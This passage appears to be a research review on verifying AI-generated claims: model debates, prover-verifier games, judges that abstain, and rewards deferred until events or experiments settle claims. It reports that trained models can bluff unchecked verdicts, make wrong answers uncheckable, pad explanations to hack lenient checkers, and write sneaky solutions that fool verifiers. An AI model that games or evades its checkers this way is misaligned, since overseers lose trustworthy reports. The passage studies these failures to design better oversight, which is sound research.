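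The researchers had eight models write questions in 44 areas of mathematics and answer one another's. A question counted only if the model that wrote it gave an answer that survived criticism. That model then either accepted the other model's answer or criticised it, and the two could argue for up to five turns each. A panel of other models voted on the criticism. If the panel was not unanimous, the dispute went to people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science.

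The question writers accepted 1,201 of the 1,819 answers and criticised 618. The panel unanimously upheld 566 criticisms and rejected 10, which left 44 for people to decide. (The last three figures add up to two more than the number of criticisms.) People also settled 17 disputes about the questions and 125 from preliminary work. They spent about 90 hours in total, or roughly half an hour per dispute.

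The ranking of the eight models hardly changed when any one of them, even GPT-3.5 from 2022, replaced the people who gave the final verdicts. Marro and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a specific criticism is right is easier than writing the questions and answers. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because models this unequal could keep the same ranking even if many verdicts were wrong. People also did not review the criticisms on which the panel was unanimous. In one example in the paper, GPT-3.5 voted against a criticism while explaining that it was valid.

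Some correct answers fail under these rules. An answer fails if a critic shows that missing steps make it impossible to check in the time allowed, or if a critic finds a real gap, even one that the answer's author fills during the argument. An accepted answer, meanwhile, may have faced only a weak critic. The 1,201 answers that the question writers accepted passed because a single model had found nothing wrong with them, and in some cases that model was GPT-3.5.

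### Training systems to write checkable answers

The methods so far check an answer that the system has already written. A *prover-verifier game* instead trains the system to write answers that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with primary-school mathematics. They trained a small model, the verifier, to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a larger model to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, the larger model earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

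As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note, this training also made solutions easier for people with limited time to check, although it had used only a small model as the verifier. A model trained only to get the right answer improved roughly twice as much in accuracy, but its solutions became harder to check.

The lost accuracy consists of problems that the system could have learned to solve but didn't, because a correct solution earns little reward if the verifier cannot follow it. Developers might avoid some of the loss by training one model to find answers and another to explain them, but this would not help when no explanation is simple enough for the verifier. The problems Kirchner and colleagues used were very easy by current standards, so the loss could be larger or smaller in research mathematics.

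### Is checking easier than producing?

These methods are most useful when an answer is easier to check than to produce. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that checking is not always easier. Writing a program that halts is easy, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it halts. By analogy, an AI system could easily produce a plan that people would find very hard to check.

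Critics replied that a checker doesn't have to deal with every possible program. It can ask for a program together with a proof that it halts, and send back anything it can't confirm. One reply compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile barely over six inches is hard to measure, but the checker can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a large number that is the product of two primes is easy to make and can be extremely hard to recognise, but the maker can remove the difficulty by supplying the two primes.

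Finding a security hole in a program can take an expert weeks, but others can usually confirm it quickly once someone points it out. The critics saw this as a reason to expect AI systems to be useful for checking one another. Wentworth's side answered that confirming one hole doesn't establish that none remain, particularly if someone is trying to hide them. They added that flaws too subtle for anyone to confirm would rarely come to light, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

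The critics' reply defends soundness better than completeness. A checker that can send back whatever it doesn't understand is hard to fool. But while a prover can always add more sand to a pile, a true theorem may have no proof that the checker can follow, and a true finding may have no practical test. Sending back every such claim keeps the checker from accepting false ones, but it also means rejecting some that are true.

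*FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the vast majority of open mathematical problems require a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can check efficiently. Lean helps with many of these if someone can formalise the argument. Even when the solution is an object, the checking program may fail to recognise it. In July 2026, two problems were removed from another benchmark of open problems because their checking programs could not reliably detect correct solutions.

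## What should a checker do with a claim it can neither confirm nor refute?

A checker that may only accept or reject has to record "I can't tell" as one or the other. In the protocol of Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, a review that runs out of time ends in rejection, even if the claim has passed every check. A *withheld verdict* is a third outcome, for claims the checker can neither confirm nor refute. The referees of Hales's proof in effect withheld a verdict on its computer calculations.

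*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an AI system that drafts rulings modelled on those of Poland's National Board of Appeal. If the case description lacks the facts needed to decide an allegation, the system marks it as undecidable rather than legally unfounded. The distinction matters in a ruling because an unfounded allegation is dismissed, whereas an undecidable one would normally lead to a request for more evidence.

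### When withholding costs least

Suppose a false acceptance costs 10, a false rejection costs 1, withholding costs 0.5 and a correct verdict costs nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the claim is correct, the expected costs are

$$\text{accept: } 10(1-p), \qquad \text{reject: } p, \qquad \text{withhold: } 0.5.$$

To minimise its expected loss, the checker should accept the claim when $p$ is above 0.95, reject it when $p$ is below 0.5, and withhold judgement in between. At $p = 0.9$, for example, the expected loss is 1 for accepting, 0.9 for rejecting and 0.5 for withholding. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) traces this approach to a rule that Chow proposed in 1957 for machines that recognise printed characters.

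In general, if the three costs are $a$, $r$ and $w$, the checker should accept above $1 - w/a$ and reject below $w/r$.

| False acceptance | False rejection | Withholding | Reject below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Lowering the penalty for withholding widens the band at both ends. With the error penalties in the first row, the band disappears once the penalty for withholding exceeds about 0.91, and the checker then does better by always answering yes or no.

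The last row matters most for surprising claims. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims that contradicted the consensus, the judge selected 116, of which 18 (15.5%) were true. If the penalty for rejecting a true claim is 1, the checker should reject all 116, even though the judge selected them. If the penalty is 5, it should withhold its verdict on them. Withholding on the 116 and rejecting the rest then gives a total penalty of 68, compared with 100 for rejecting all 1,000 claims and 990 for accepting the 116 and rejecting the rest.

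This assumes that the checker estimates $p$ accurately. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.97 to claims that are correct only 70% of the time. It will accept them at an average loss of 3 each, six times the loss from withholding. A checker whose probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1 will rarely withhold, so the third option makes little difference to its results.

Accurate probabilities aren't enough either. A checker that assigns 0.7 to every claim, when 70% of them are correct, is perfectly calibrated but withholds judgment on all of them. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point about models that answer questions in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. To choose the right cases to decide, a model has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

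### Judges that abstain

A developer can tell a judge to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, but a threshold set by hand doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets the threshold using answers whose correctness is already known. It picks the most permissive threshold at which an upper confidence limit on the judge's error rate stays below a target. For example, if a judge is wrong on 12 of the 300 answers that pass a threshold, its observed error rate is 4%, but the 95% upper limit is about 6.4%, so the threshold meets a target of 10% but not one of 5%.

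When a checker is too uncertain about a claim, it can search the web and try again, and abstain only if it is still too uncertain. One study tested this approach with four small judge models on four sets of factual questions. With a target of at most 20% wrong verdicts, the largest judge, Qwen3-14B, decided about 45% of the cases on one set without searching. Searching let the judges decide substantially more cases while keeping to the target.

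The guarantee covers only claims of the same kind as the calibration answers. It also limits false acceptances and false rejections combined, so most of the remaining errors could be false rejections. For a new proof or an unexpected finding, a developer has few comparable claims with known answers, and a web search will mostly return the existing consensus. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to judges that choose among more than two options, but calibrating these judges on familiar cases would have the same weakness.

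Judges also sometimes fail to abstain when they are explicitly allowed to. Xu gave judges evidence about factual claims and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, a panel of three models chose "supported" or "refuted" 18.7% of the time. Four newer judges working alone did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims, although the instructions forbade it and gave three examples of the "conflicting" verdict. These four did so about as often when the evidence was insufficient.

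One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, so a rule that withholds verdicts when confidence is low would not have withheld this one.

Lack of ability does not seem to be the main reason the judges wrongly choose a side. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had made this error. The other two judges did not meet Xu's conditions for a valid test. Voting, confidence thresholds and a separate check of the evidence each left many of the errors uncorrected. These rates depend on the dataset's labels, and nobody has independently confirmed those for conflicting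 evidence.

A judge that abstains leaves an existing claim undecided, whereas a model that answers "I don't know" makes no claim for a checker to reject. *AbstentionBench* (2025), for example, tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. It uses a second model to decide whether they did, and that model agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

Answering models seem just as reluctant to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models of the time how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and allowed them to abstain. If a correct answer earns one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is 1 point, and more than 99% sure when the penalty is 100 points. The models almost never abstained at either penalty.

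### Withheld verdicts in training

In the first of the earlier groups of eight responses, the checker rejected two novel correct responses and four wrong ones. Suppose it now withholds its verdict on the two novel responses, and the training algorithm leaves them out of the average. The other six have an average reward of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.471. Accepted responses get an advantage of +1.41, and rejected ones get −0.71. The novel responses get 0 instead of their previous −0.58, so training no longer pushes the model away from them.

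Counting withheld answers as half right would go too far. The average of all eight would be 0.375, and the withheld answers would get +0.30, so training would encourage answers that the checker cannot judge.

Some recent training methods already do something like assigning zero to doubtful cases. *SetGRPO* (2026) discards the update from a whole group of responses if it fails a test that allows for uncertainty in the grades. *VICT* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, adjusts the ordinary advantage using a verifier's evidence and sets the adjustment to zero when the evidence is missing or ambiguous.

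But a zero also gives the model an incentive to make wrong answers uncheckable. If a wrong answer is too vague or too complicated to check, its advantage is 0 instead of −0.71, the same as for a novel correct answer. An answer whose chance of being accepted is below the group's average reward has a negative expected advantage, so making it uncheckable raises that advantage to 0. As the weakest answers become uncheckable, the average reward of the remaining ones rises, and evasion starts to help answers that were previously above the average.

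Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a very similar incentive. A model had to say whether a program was correct. If it answered "buggy", it had to supply an input on which the program failed, and a checker could confirm this. No such test can confirm that a program is correct, so the reward for answering "correct" was a fixed payment $b$ without any check. On a buggy program, the model could take the sure payment by bluffing or try for a larger reward $r$ with a probability $p$ of success. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives when

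$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

They trained small models on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run above this threshold collapsed, which they defined as ending with honest verdicts on at most 20% of the relevant cases. Most runs well below it did. Just below it, a model could sometimes recover because training with a real checker raised $p$. At a ratio of 0.95 on one logic task, all four such runs fell at first and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Four runs with random rewards of the same initial average collapsed, because improving did not increase the model's reward.

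Leaving withheld answers out of the average has the same effect as giving them the average reward of the decided ones. In the group of eight, $b$ and $pr$ are then both 1/3, so the ratio is exactly 1. The ratio stays at 1 as the model improves, because the reward for a withheld answer rises with the model's success rate. By Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, the zero is therefore on the edge of the range in which bluffing takes over.

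### Making evasion unprofitable

A small penalty for withheld answers would move the ratio to the safe side. If they get −0.2 instead of 0, evasion improves the expected score only for answers with less than about a 24% chance of acceptance. The novel correct answer then also gets −0.2, which is still better than −0.58. But to deter a model that is certain to be wrong, the penalty would have to be 0.71, and withheld answers would then score as low as rejected ones.

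Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments are the closest test of such a penalty, because lowering $b$ makes an unchecked answer less attractive. Bottman and Oblomkov also found that the difference in reward can be too large. At a ratio of 3, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, because they had learned to answer "buggy" too readily. A more promising option was to start with a generous reward for checkable answers and reduce it once the model had improved. On the harder logic task, this kept honesty at 67% or more in three runs, while training at the same reduced ratio from the start had left it at 47% or less.

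Researchers have tested other rewards on models that answer questions. *TIAR* (2026) notes that a common scheme, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, makes abstaining worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. It proposes a reward for abstaining that varies with the model's success rate on the question, from +1 if every attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds. That may suit a model that admits it doesn't know. If applied to withheld claims, it would give the highest reward to an uncheckable answer on the questions the model always gets wrong.

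Training can also penalize the judge for leaving a claim unresolved. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge of computer-use agents and gives unresolved verdicts the lowest reward, to stop the judge from using up its checks without deciding. By the rule above, a judge that loses more by withholding a verdict than by being wrong should never withhold one. This is sensible if further checks can settle the case but harmful if they can't.

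Another possible remedy is to limit how often the checker may abstain. In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used a rule that accepts a verdict, consults a second checker or abstains. Abstaining cancels the training update, and the rule must let through a minimum share of updates. The table compares this rule with simpler ones.

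| Rule | Updates applied | Harmful share of those applied | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply every update | 100% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Abstain at random | 41% | 9.6% | 69.8% |
| Abstain when uncertain | 32% | 7.5% | 73.2% |
| Abstain or consult a second checker | 41% | 7.0% | 74.1% |
| Always consult a second checker | 74% | 6.7% | 73.5% |

The improvement came from choosing the right updates to cancel, since cancelling them at random didn't help. But the model was tiny, and GSM8K answers are numbers that are easy to compare with a key, so the model had little opportunity to become evasive. The experiment shows that selective withholding can improve training, but not that a limit prevents evasion. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) comes closer to testing deterrence. It rewards a search agent for declining questions it would probably get wrong, and adjusts that reward with a penalty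 calculated over the whole batch to keep the agent from declining too often. When claims are beyond the checker's ability, evasive answers can use up a limit of this kind and leave too little room for novel ones.

The remedy that best separates the two is to let the checker withhold a verdict only if it states what would settle the claim, such as a counterexample to look for, an experiment to run or a lemma to formalise. The closest test again used a model that answers questions rather than one that checks claims. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for the clarification it gives after declining to answer, if a second model approves the clarification. The answering model first needed examples to imitate, because otherwise it would have struggled to write clarifications good enough to earn the reward. The second model was strict, so it probably rejected some good clarifications.

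None of these experiments required a system to say what would settle a claim that its judge had withheld. A system could meet such a requirement by naming a test that nobody could run in practice. Moya and colleagues proved that the record of verdicts is insufficient for detecting false acceptances, and it seems no more useful for telling novel claims from evasive ones. Developers would therefore still need experts to examine a sample of the withheld claims.

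### Does withholding let persuasive falsehoods in?

The main objection is that a checker lenient towards surprising claims will accept persuasive falsehoods. Lenient checkers can do serious harm in training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked an action. A program could compute exactly which facts mattered. One lenient checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three would do. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

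This checker did harm in all ten replications, but the harm was clear in only seven. Lenient checkers also did more damage than strict ones at the same rate of ranking errors, though the size of the difference is uncertain. Arunkumar and colleagues cite another study, with random errors on GSM8K, in which false rejections did more damage than false acceptances.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem with medical answers. A weak checker's rate of undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. After step 200, the model trained with this checker lost a quarter of its gains on a separate medical benchmark, while one trained with a stronger checker kept improving. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite a fact-checking study in which people were misled too. Explanations by language models made them faster but led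 them to accept convincing wrong answers.

The reply is that the checkers in these training experiments gave credit to bad answers, which a checker does not do when it withholds a verdict. Xu compares this to the philosophy of assertion, where a person can believe something without being entitled to assert it. Likewise, a judge may lean towards a claim while a separate rule determines whether that leaning becomes a verdict.

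This answers the objection for deciding what to publish or act on, as long as nobody treats "not refuted" as approval. It is only a partial answer in training, because an AI system still scores higher if it persuades the checker to withhold judgment on a false claim than if the checker rejects the claim.

Even outside training, withheld claims take up reviewers' time, and the cost rule limits how many false ones are worth keeping. In the example with 1,000 claims, withholding judgment on the 116 is better under this rule than rejecting them if the penalty for a false rejection is 5. If systems became persuasive enough to raise the number of false claims in that group from 98 to more than 162, it would be better to reject the whole group, including the 18 true claims.

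## Can the verdict wait until the claim is settled?

A checker that can't judge a claim today may be able to look up the answer next month. *Deferred verification* means recording a claim now and scoring it when an event, an experiment or a better checker can settle it. A withheld verdict may simply stay withheld, whereas deferred verification fixes in advance what will decide the claim. It has five steps:

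1. The system states its claim, gives the probability that the claim is true, and names what will settle it and by what date.
2. A program stores all this with the system's full response. It gives no reward yet, so training makes the response neither more nor less likely.
3. On the settlement date, the program looks up the outcome.
4. It scores the stated probability against the outcome.
5. The training algorithm uses that score as the reward for the stored response and updates the model.

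In 1984, for example, a system could have claimed that clearing the newly discovered stomach bacteria would prevent most duodenal ulcers from returning within a year. It could have given this a probability of 0.7 and named a randomised trial as the test. A trial published in 1988 would have settled the claim in the system's favour.

### Scoring a probability

The usual score is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better, so developers use the negative of the score as the reward.

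Suppose that 70% of a system's surprising claims of a certain kind are true, but the consensus is that each has only a 10% chance of being true. The table shows the penalties for different reports.

| Probability reported | Cost if true | Cost if false | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the consensus) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 (the true rate) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
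| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

In general, if a share $p$ of the claims is true and the system reports $q$, the average cost is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The system can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if the system reports the true rate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that misrepresenting one's beliefs cannot improve a Brier score.

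A checker that follows the consensus would mark all these claims false. Reporting 0.1 would then incur a penalty of 0.01 and reporting 0.7 a penalty of 0.49, so the answer that pleases the checker would score better by 0.48. If reports are scored against outcomes instead, the honest answer scores better by 0.36.

Honest reporting scores better only on average, since 30% of the claims are false and the consensus scores better on those. But after ten independent claims, a system that reports 0.7 has about a 95% chance of being ahead of one that reports 0.1. The score doesn't reward dissent itself, because reporting 0.7 beats reporting 0.1 only if more than 40% of the claims are true. If the consensus is right and only 10% are true, the average penalty is 0.45 for reporting 0.7 and 0.09 for reporting 0.1.

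### Waiting for events

Researchers have tested this most directly in forecasting, because events settle the claims whatever a judge thinks of them. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and 100,000 automatically generated ones. The events were already over, but the researchers gave the model only headlines from before a chosen date. They used each question once, in chronological order, because a model that sees a question again after a training update has in effect already learned the outcome.

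On 1,265 later questions, the trained model averaged a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better) when the researchers combined seven forecasts per question. It had started at 0.215, and o1, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices were still clearly the best forecaster, at 0.151.

A forecaster that is less accurate than the crowd can still be right often enough for its disagreements to be informative. Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet on every question, on whichever side the model thought was underpriced. After deducting one cent per trade for costs, the model would have earned $52 and o1 would have earned $39. Profit depends on more than accuracy, but the result suggests that the model's disagreements with the crowd contained some information.

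The training algorithm can remove the Brier score's incentive for honest reporting. Suppose that claims of some kind are true 90% of the time, and that half the responses in a group report 0.9 and half report 1.0. The average Brier penalty is 0.09 for the honest report and 0.10 for the overconfident one. However, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the better-scoring half gets +1 and the other half gets −1, whatever the size of the gap. The overconfident responses score slightly better 90% of the time and much worse 10% of the time, but after the division their average advantage is $0.9 - 0.1 = +0.8$, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

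Turtel and colleagues observed this with ordinary GRPO, after which 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the share fell to 7.9%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Their final model used a related algorithm that also omits this division, together with penalties for unreadable text. *Future-as-Label* (2026) extends the same approach and reports substantial gains in accuracy and calibration over strong models without this training.

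Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that waits for the real outcomes before rewarding the model. At 20:00 each day, their program collects questions that should be answerable the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. A model searches the web and gives a probability, and the program stores the whole process. At 20:30 the next day, the program looks up the answers, adds the rewards and updates the model.

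They trained three small open models in this way for eight days, with 500 questions a day. They saved a version of each model after each day, then tested every version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. On a separate set of harder questions in other formats, all three trained models beat their untrained versions.

The models could look up prediction markets during their searches, and Han and colleagues did not measure how much this helped. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to find the consensus and repeat it. That is a good way to forecast most events, but it would not help a system recognise when the consensus is wrong. Average scores don't measure how well the models did on questions where the crowd was confidently mistaken, which are the questions most like a wrongly rejected claim.

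### Waiting for experiments

Some claims can't be settled just by waiting, because someone has to run an experiment. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proposes a "reality-settled reward" for such claims. The system would break its reasoning into precise claims, each with a probability. Because experiments are slow, a second model, the *world model*, would predict their results and supply a provisional reward immediately. Real results would later settle the claims, and the world model would learn only from those results. If its predictions strayed too far from them, training would rely less on the world model and more on experiments.

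Under this design, a mistaken consensus could still influence the world model's first predictions, but experiments would gradually correct them. Reddy M and Karmakar have tested only the correction step, and only on computer programs. They have not built the record of claims, the full world model or an internal market in which copies of the system would stake points on claims.

In their most realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs and compared four ways of rewarding the programs. A simple scoring model rated each program without running it.

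| Source of the reward | Final reward | Final score when the code was run |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Scoring model, updated with a language model's verdicts | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Scoring model, updated with real test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Real test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

With a fixed scoring model, the programs' real score rose to 0.617 and then collapsed, while the model's ratings of them kept rising. Running a tenth of the programs and updating the scoring model every 25 steps prevented most of the drop.

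This is encouraging evidence that a few settled claims can keep a weaker checker useful, but it comes from one training run per method. The experiment also involved no real waiting, because running a short program takes moments. The researchers had planned to use the scoring model's measured error as a warning that its ratings were becoming misleading, but the rank correlation between the error and how misleading the ratings were was only 0.06, below the minimum of 0.5 they had set in advance.

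How a judge is given the settled results also matters. In another experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar had a small Claude model rate code without running it. When they showed it a list of its past mistakes, the average error of its ratings rose from 0.352 to 0.397. When they instead trained a small model on the test results to correct the ratings, the error fell to 0.146.

The collapse in the table came from false acceptance, because the scoring model overrated bad programs. To find false rejections, a developer also has to test claims that the checker rates poorly. In the researchers' artificial tasks, testing the programs that the checker rated highest required about a tenth as many tests as testing random ones. This method finds overrated programs efficiently, but it could leave an underrated one untested indefinitely. On real code the advantage disappeared, and with 720 tests random selection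 produced a slightly better checker.

### Judging advice by its consequences

When a claim is advice, what happens to the people who follow it can show whether it was right. In ordinary feedback training, people rate advice before they see the consequences, so their rating depends on a prediction, which the advice itself may have made too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead collects the rating after they see the consequences.

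Real consequences can be slow or harmful, so a model simulates them. A chatbot recommends a product, a simulated customer decides whether to buy it, and the model simulates whether the product meets the customer's needs. The customer rates the advice only after seeing that outcome. The simulation need not include the conversation, so the chatbot can't use what it says there to make the outcome look better. The simulated outcomes may be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort them.

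Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot with immediate ratings and another with ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model played the customer in training, and 200 people then shopped with the chatbots' help. Before learning the outcome, they rated the chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned it, the rating fell to 2.65 for the chatbot trained with immediate ratings and stayed at 3.71 for the other. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

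The researchers also scored each decision. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and the cheapest suitable product scored 1. The average was −0.16 with immediate ratings and 0.43 with hindsight.

The shopping tests had a table of every product's features, so there was a correct answer to reveal. A new medical claim has no such table. A model trained on the medical literature of 1980 would probably have simulated a patient whose ulcer returned after antibiotics, and the checker, judging in hindsight, would have confirmed the mistaken consensus. Simulated outcomes can therefore stop a system from misleading its checker, but they can't settle a claim that the simulator can't evaluate either, though real consequences could.

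### Returning to old claims

The developer can also store a claim, with its argument and first verdict, and run each new checker over it. In the olympiad tests, for example, GPT-5 mini accepted many answers that Omni-Judge had rejected. A new checker would also review the claims for which the old one had withheld a verdict. Storage costs little, but the developer has to keep the full argument, because a later checker can't check a proof from its conclusion alone.

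Using a late verdict in training is harder, because the model has changed in the meantime. In GRPO, the size of the update from a stored response depends partly on how likely the current model is to produce that response. If a word has become a hundred times less likely since the model wrote the response, accepting the response strengthens that word about a hundredth as much. So if an early rejection has taught the model to avoid an answer, a later correction through the same algorithm may have very little effect. This is a strong reason to withhold the reward until the claim is settled. A developer could also train the current model directly to imitate the response that turned out to be correct.

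A tester can avoid the wait by picking a past date, hiding everything later from the system, and asking about claims that have been settled since then. Hiding all later information is difficult. A question with no fixed deadline, such as "Will this happen?", can be settled early only if the event happens, so its presence in a collection of settled questions gives away the answer. Turtel and colleagues therefore restricted their test to questions originally scheduled to close before they compiled it. They also used another model to find headlines that contained later information, and removed the affected questions.

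Wu, Lu and colleagues applied the idea to science in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). They collected 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026 and turned them into questions. Some asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, and others described an altered version that did not happen. They tested each of six models on events later than its training data.

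On the yes/no questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time, and no model exceeded 52.6%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57.0%. But when asked which of several approaches would produce an advance, GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time. On average, it predicted that advances would appear 9.5 months later than they did.

One question concerned drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine. Researchers had found that one type strengthened pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 rated the finding unlikely by the deadline because it was so new and specific. It then answered "yes" to an altered, false version in which the drugs did not strengthen pain relief.

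These models had no data or argument for the findings, so they might do much better judging a finished paper. But the results suggest that a checker relying only on its sense of what is plausible can hardly tell a surprising true finding from a false variation on it. The models scored about the same on events before and after their training data ended, so remembered answers probably had little effect.

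Reddy M and Karmakar propose using hidden dates for training too, with millions of past claims from papers, markets and code, but they have not built this. Anyone building a scientific version would also have to decide what counts as settled, because publication shows only that a result appeared, and a later study may overturn it.

### When nothing will settle the claim

Some claims will never have a clear outcome. For example, it may be impossible to verify a policy's effects, because nobody can observe the same country without the policy. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays people for good forecasts even if nobody observes the outcome.

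Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast then stands in for the truth, because the last participant has seen the most information. Each earlier participant earns the amount by which they brought the market closer to it. If the previous forecast was $m$, theirs is $q$ and the final one is $r$, they receive

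$$r \ln\frac{q}{m} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-m}.$$

Someone who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.17 if the market ends at 0.8 and loses 0.26 if it ends at 0.3.

Participants could try to profit by misleading the final forecaster. To prevent this, the last $k$ participants receive a flat fee, so there are always at least $k$ steps between a scored forecast and the final one. If the later participants all bring independent evidence, that evidence outweighs the effect of any one misleading forecast. The market designer can choose how long the market usually lasts. With $k = 10$ and an ending probability of 1/30, an average of 30 people take part, and about 20 of them receive a payment based on their forecast.

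Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. There are other equilibria. In one, everyone repeats the same number, so nobody improves on the previous forecast or earns anything from the score. In another, everyone swaps the meanings of yes and no.

The proof requires fully rational participants who start from the same beliefs and whose evidence is independent given the truth. Language models are unlikely to meet the last condition, since Kohli found that their errors tend to coincide. The market could then settle on a shared mistake. A participant with strong new evidence could change the result, but only if later participants recognise how strong it is.

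Evidence from people is limited. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews experiments with earlier designs of self-resolving markets. In one, where people estimated the share of black balls, a self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one, though participants may not have understood the difference between the two. In another, self-resolving markets did slightly worse.

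### The limits of waiting

The model that made a claim may go out of use before the claim is settled. Ten years passed between the first full study of the ulcer bacteria and the US panel's recommendation, and sixteen between Hales's announcement of his proof and its formal verification. Han and colleagues asked questions about the next day, and still discarded 35.65% of them because they could not retrieve an answer at the scheduled time. Prediction markets have a similar problem because traders' money is tied up until the question is settled. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) studies this with simulated traders. In its pilot runs, the cautious traders put most or all of their money elsewhere.

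The record of claims can outlast the model, so a developer can use the record to train a successor. A system can also name smaller claims that can be settled sooner. The claim about ulcers, for instance, depends on whether the treatment clears the bacteria, which doctors can check long before they know how many ulcers return.

Another response is to score the investigation before the outcome is known. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems whose outcomes may take months or years. A judge reads the record of a system's work and scores six abilities: using tools, repairing errors, considering alternatives, staying coherent, supporting claims with evidence, and stating where a conclusion stops applying. The judge doesn't see the outcome or the system's identity, so it can't simply reward success or reputation.

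Process scores are available immediately, but they come from another checker with its own evaluation ceiling. A judge can see that a system ran a test and corrected an error, yet be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar method is sound. Han and colleagues object that process scores reward something other than the accuracy of the prediction. The scores seem best suited to provisional rewards, which a developer could compare with outcomes as claims settle. If investigations with high scores were right no more often than others, the developer would know to stop relying on the scores.

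Claims that settle quickly can also crowd out deep ones. At the rate in *FutureWorld*, a model would receive the answers to about 470,000 next-day questions in the four years a medical trial takes to settle one claim. A system that chooses its own claims has a further reason to prefer easy ones, because it could lower its average penalty by making only obvious claims. An honest report on a claim that is 99% certain has an average penalty of about 0.01, compared with 0.21 for the surprising claims in the Brier example.

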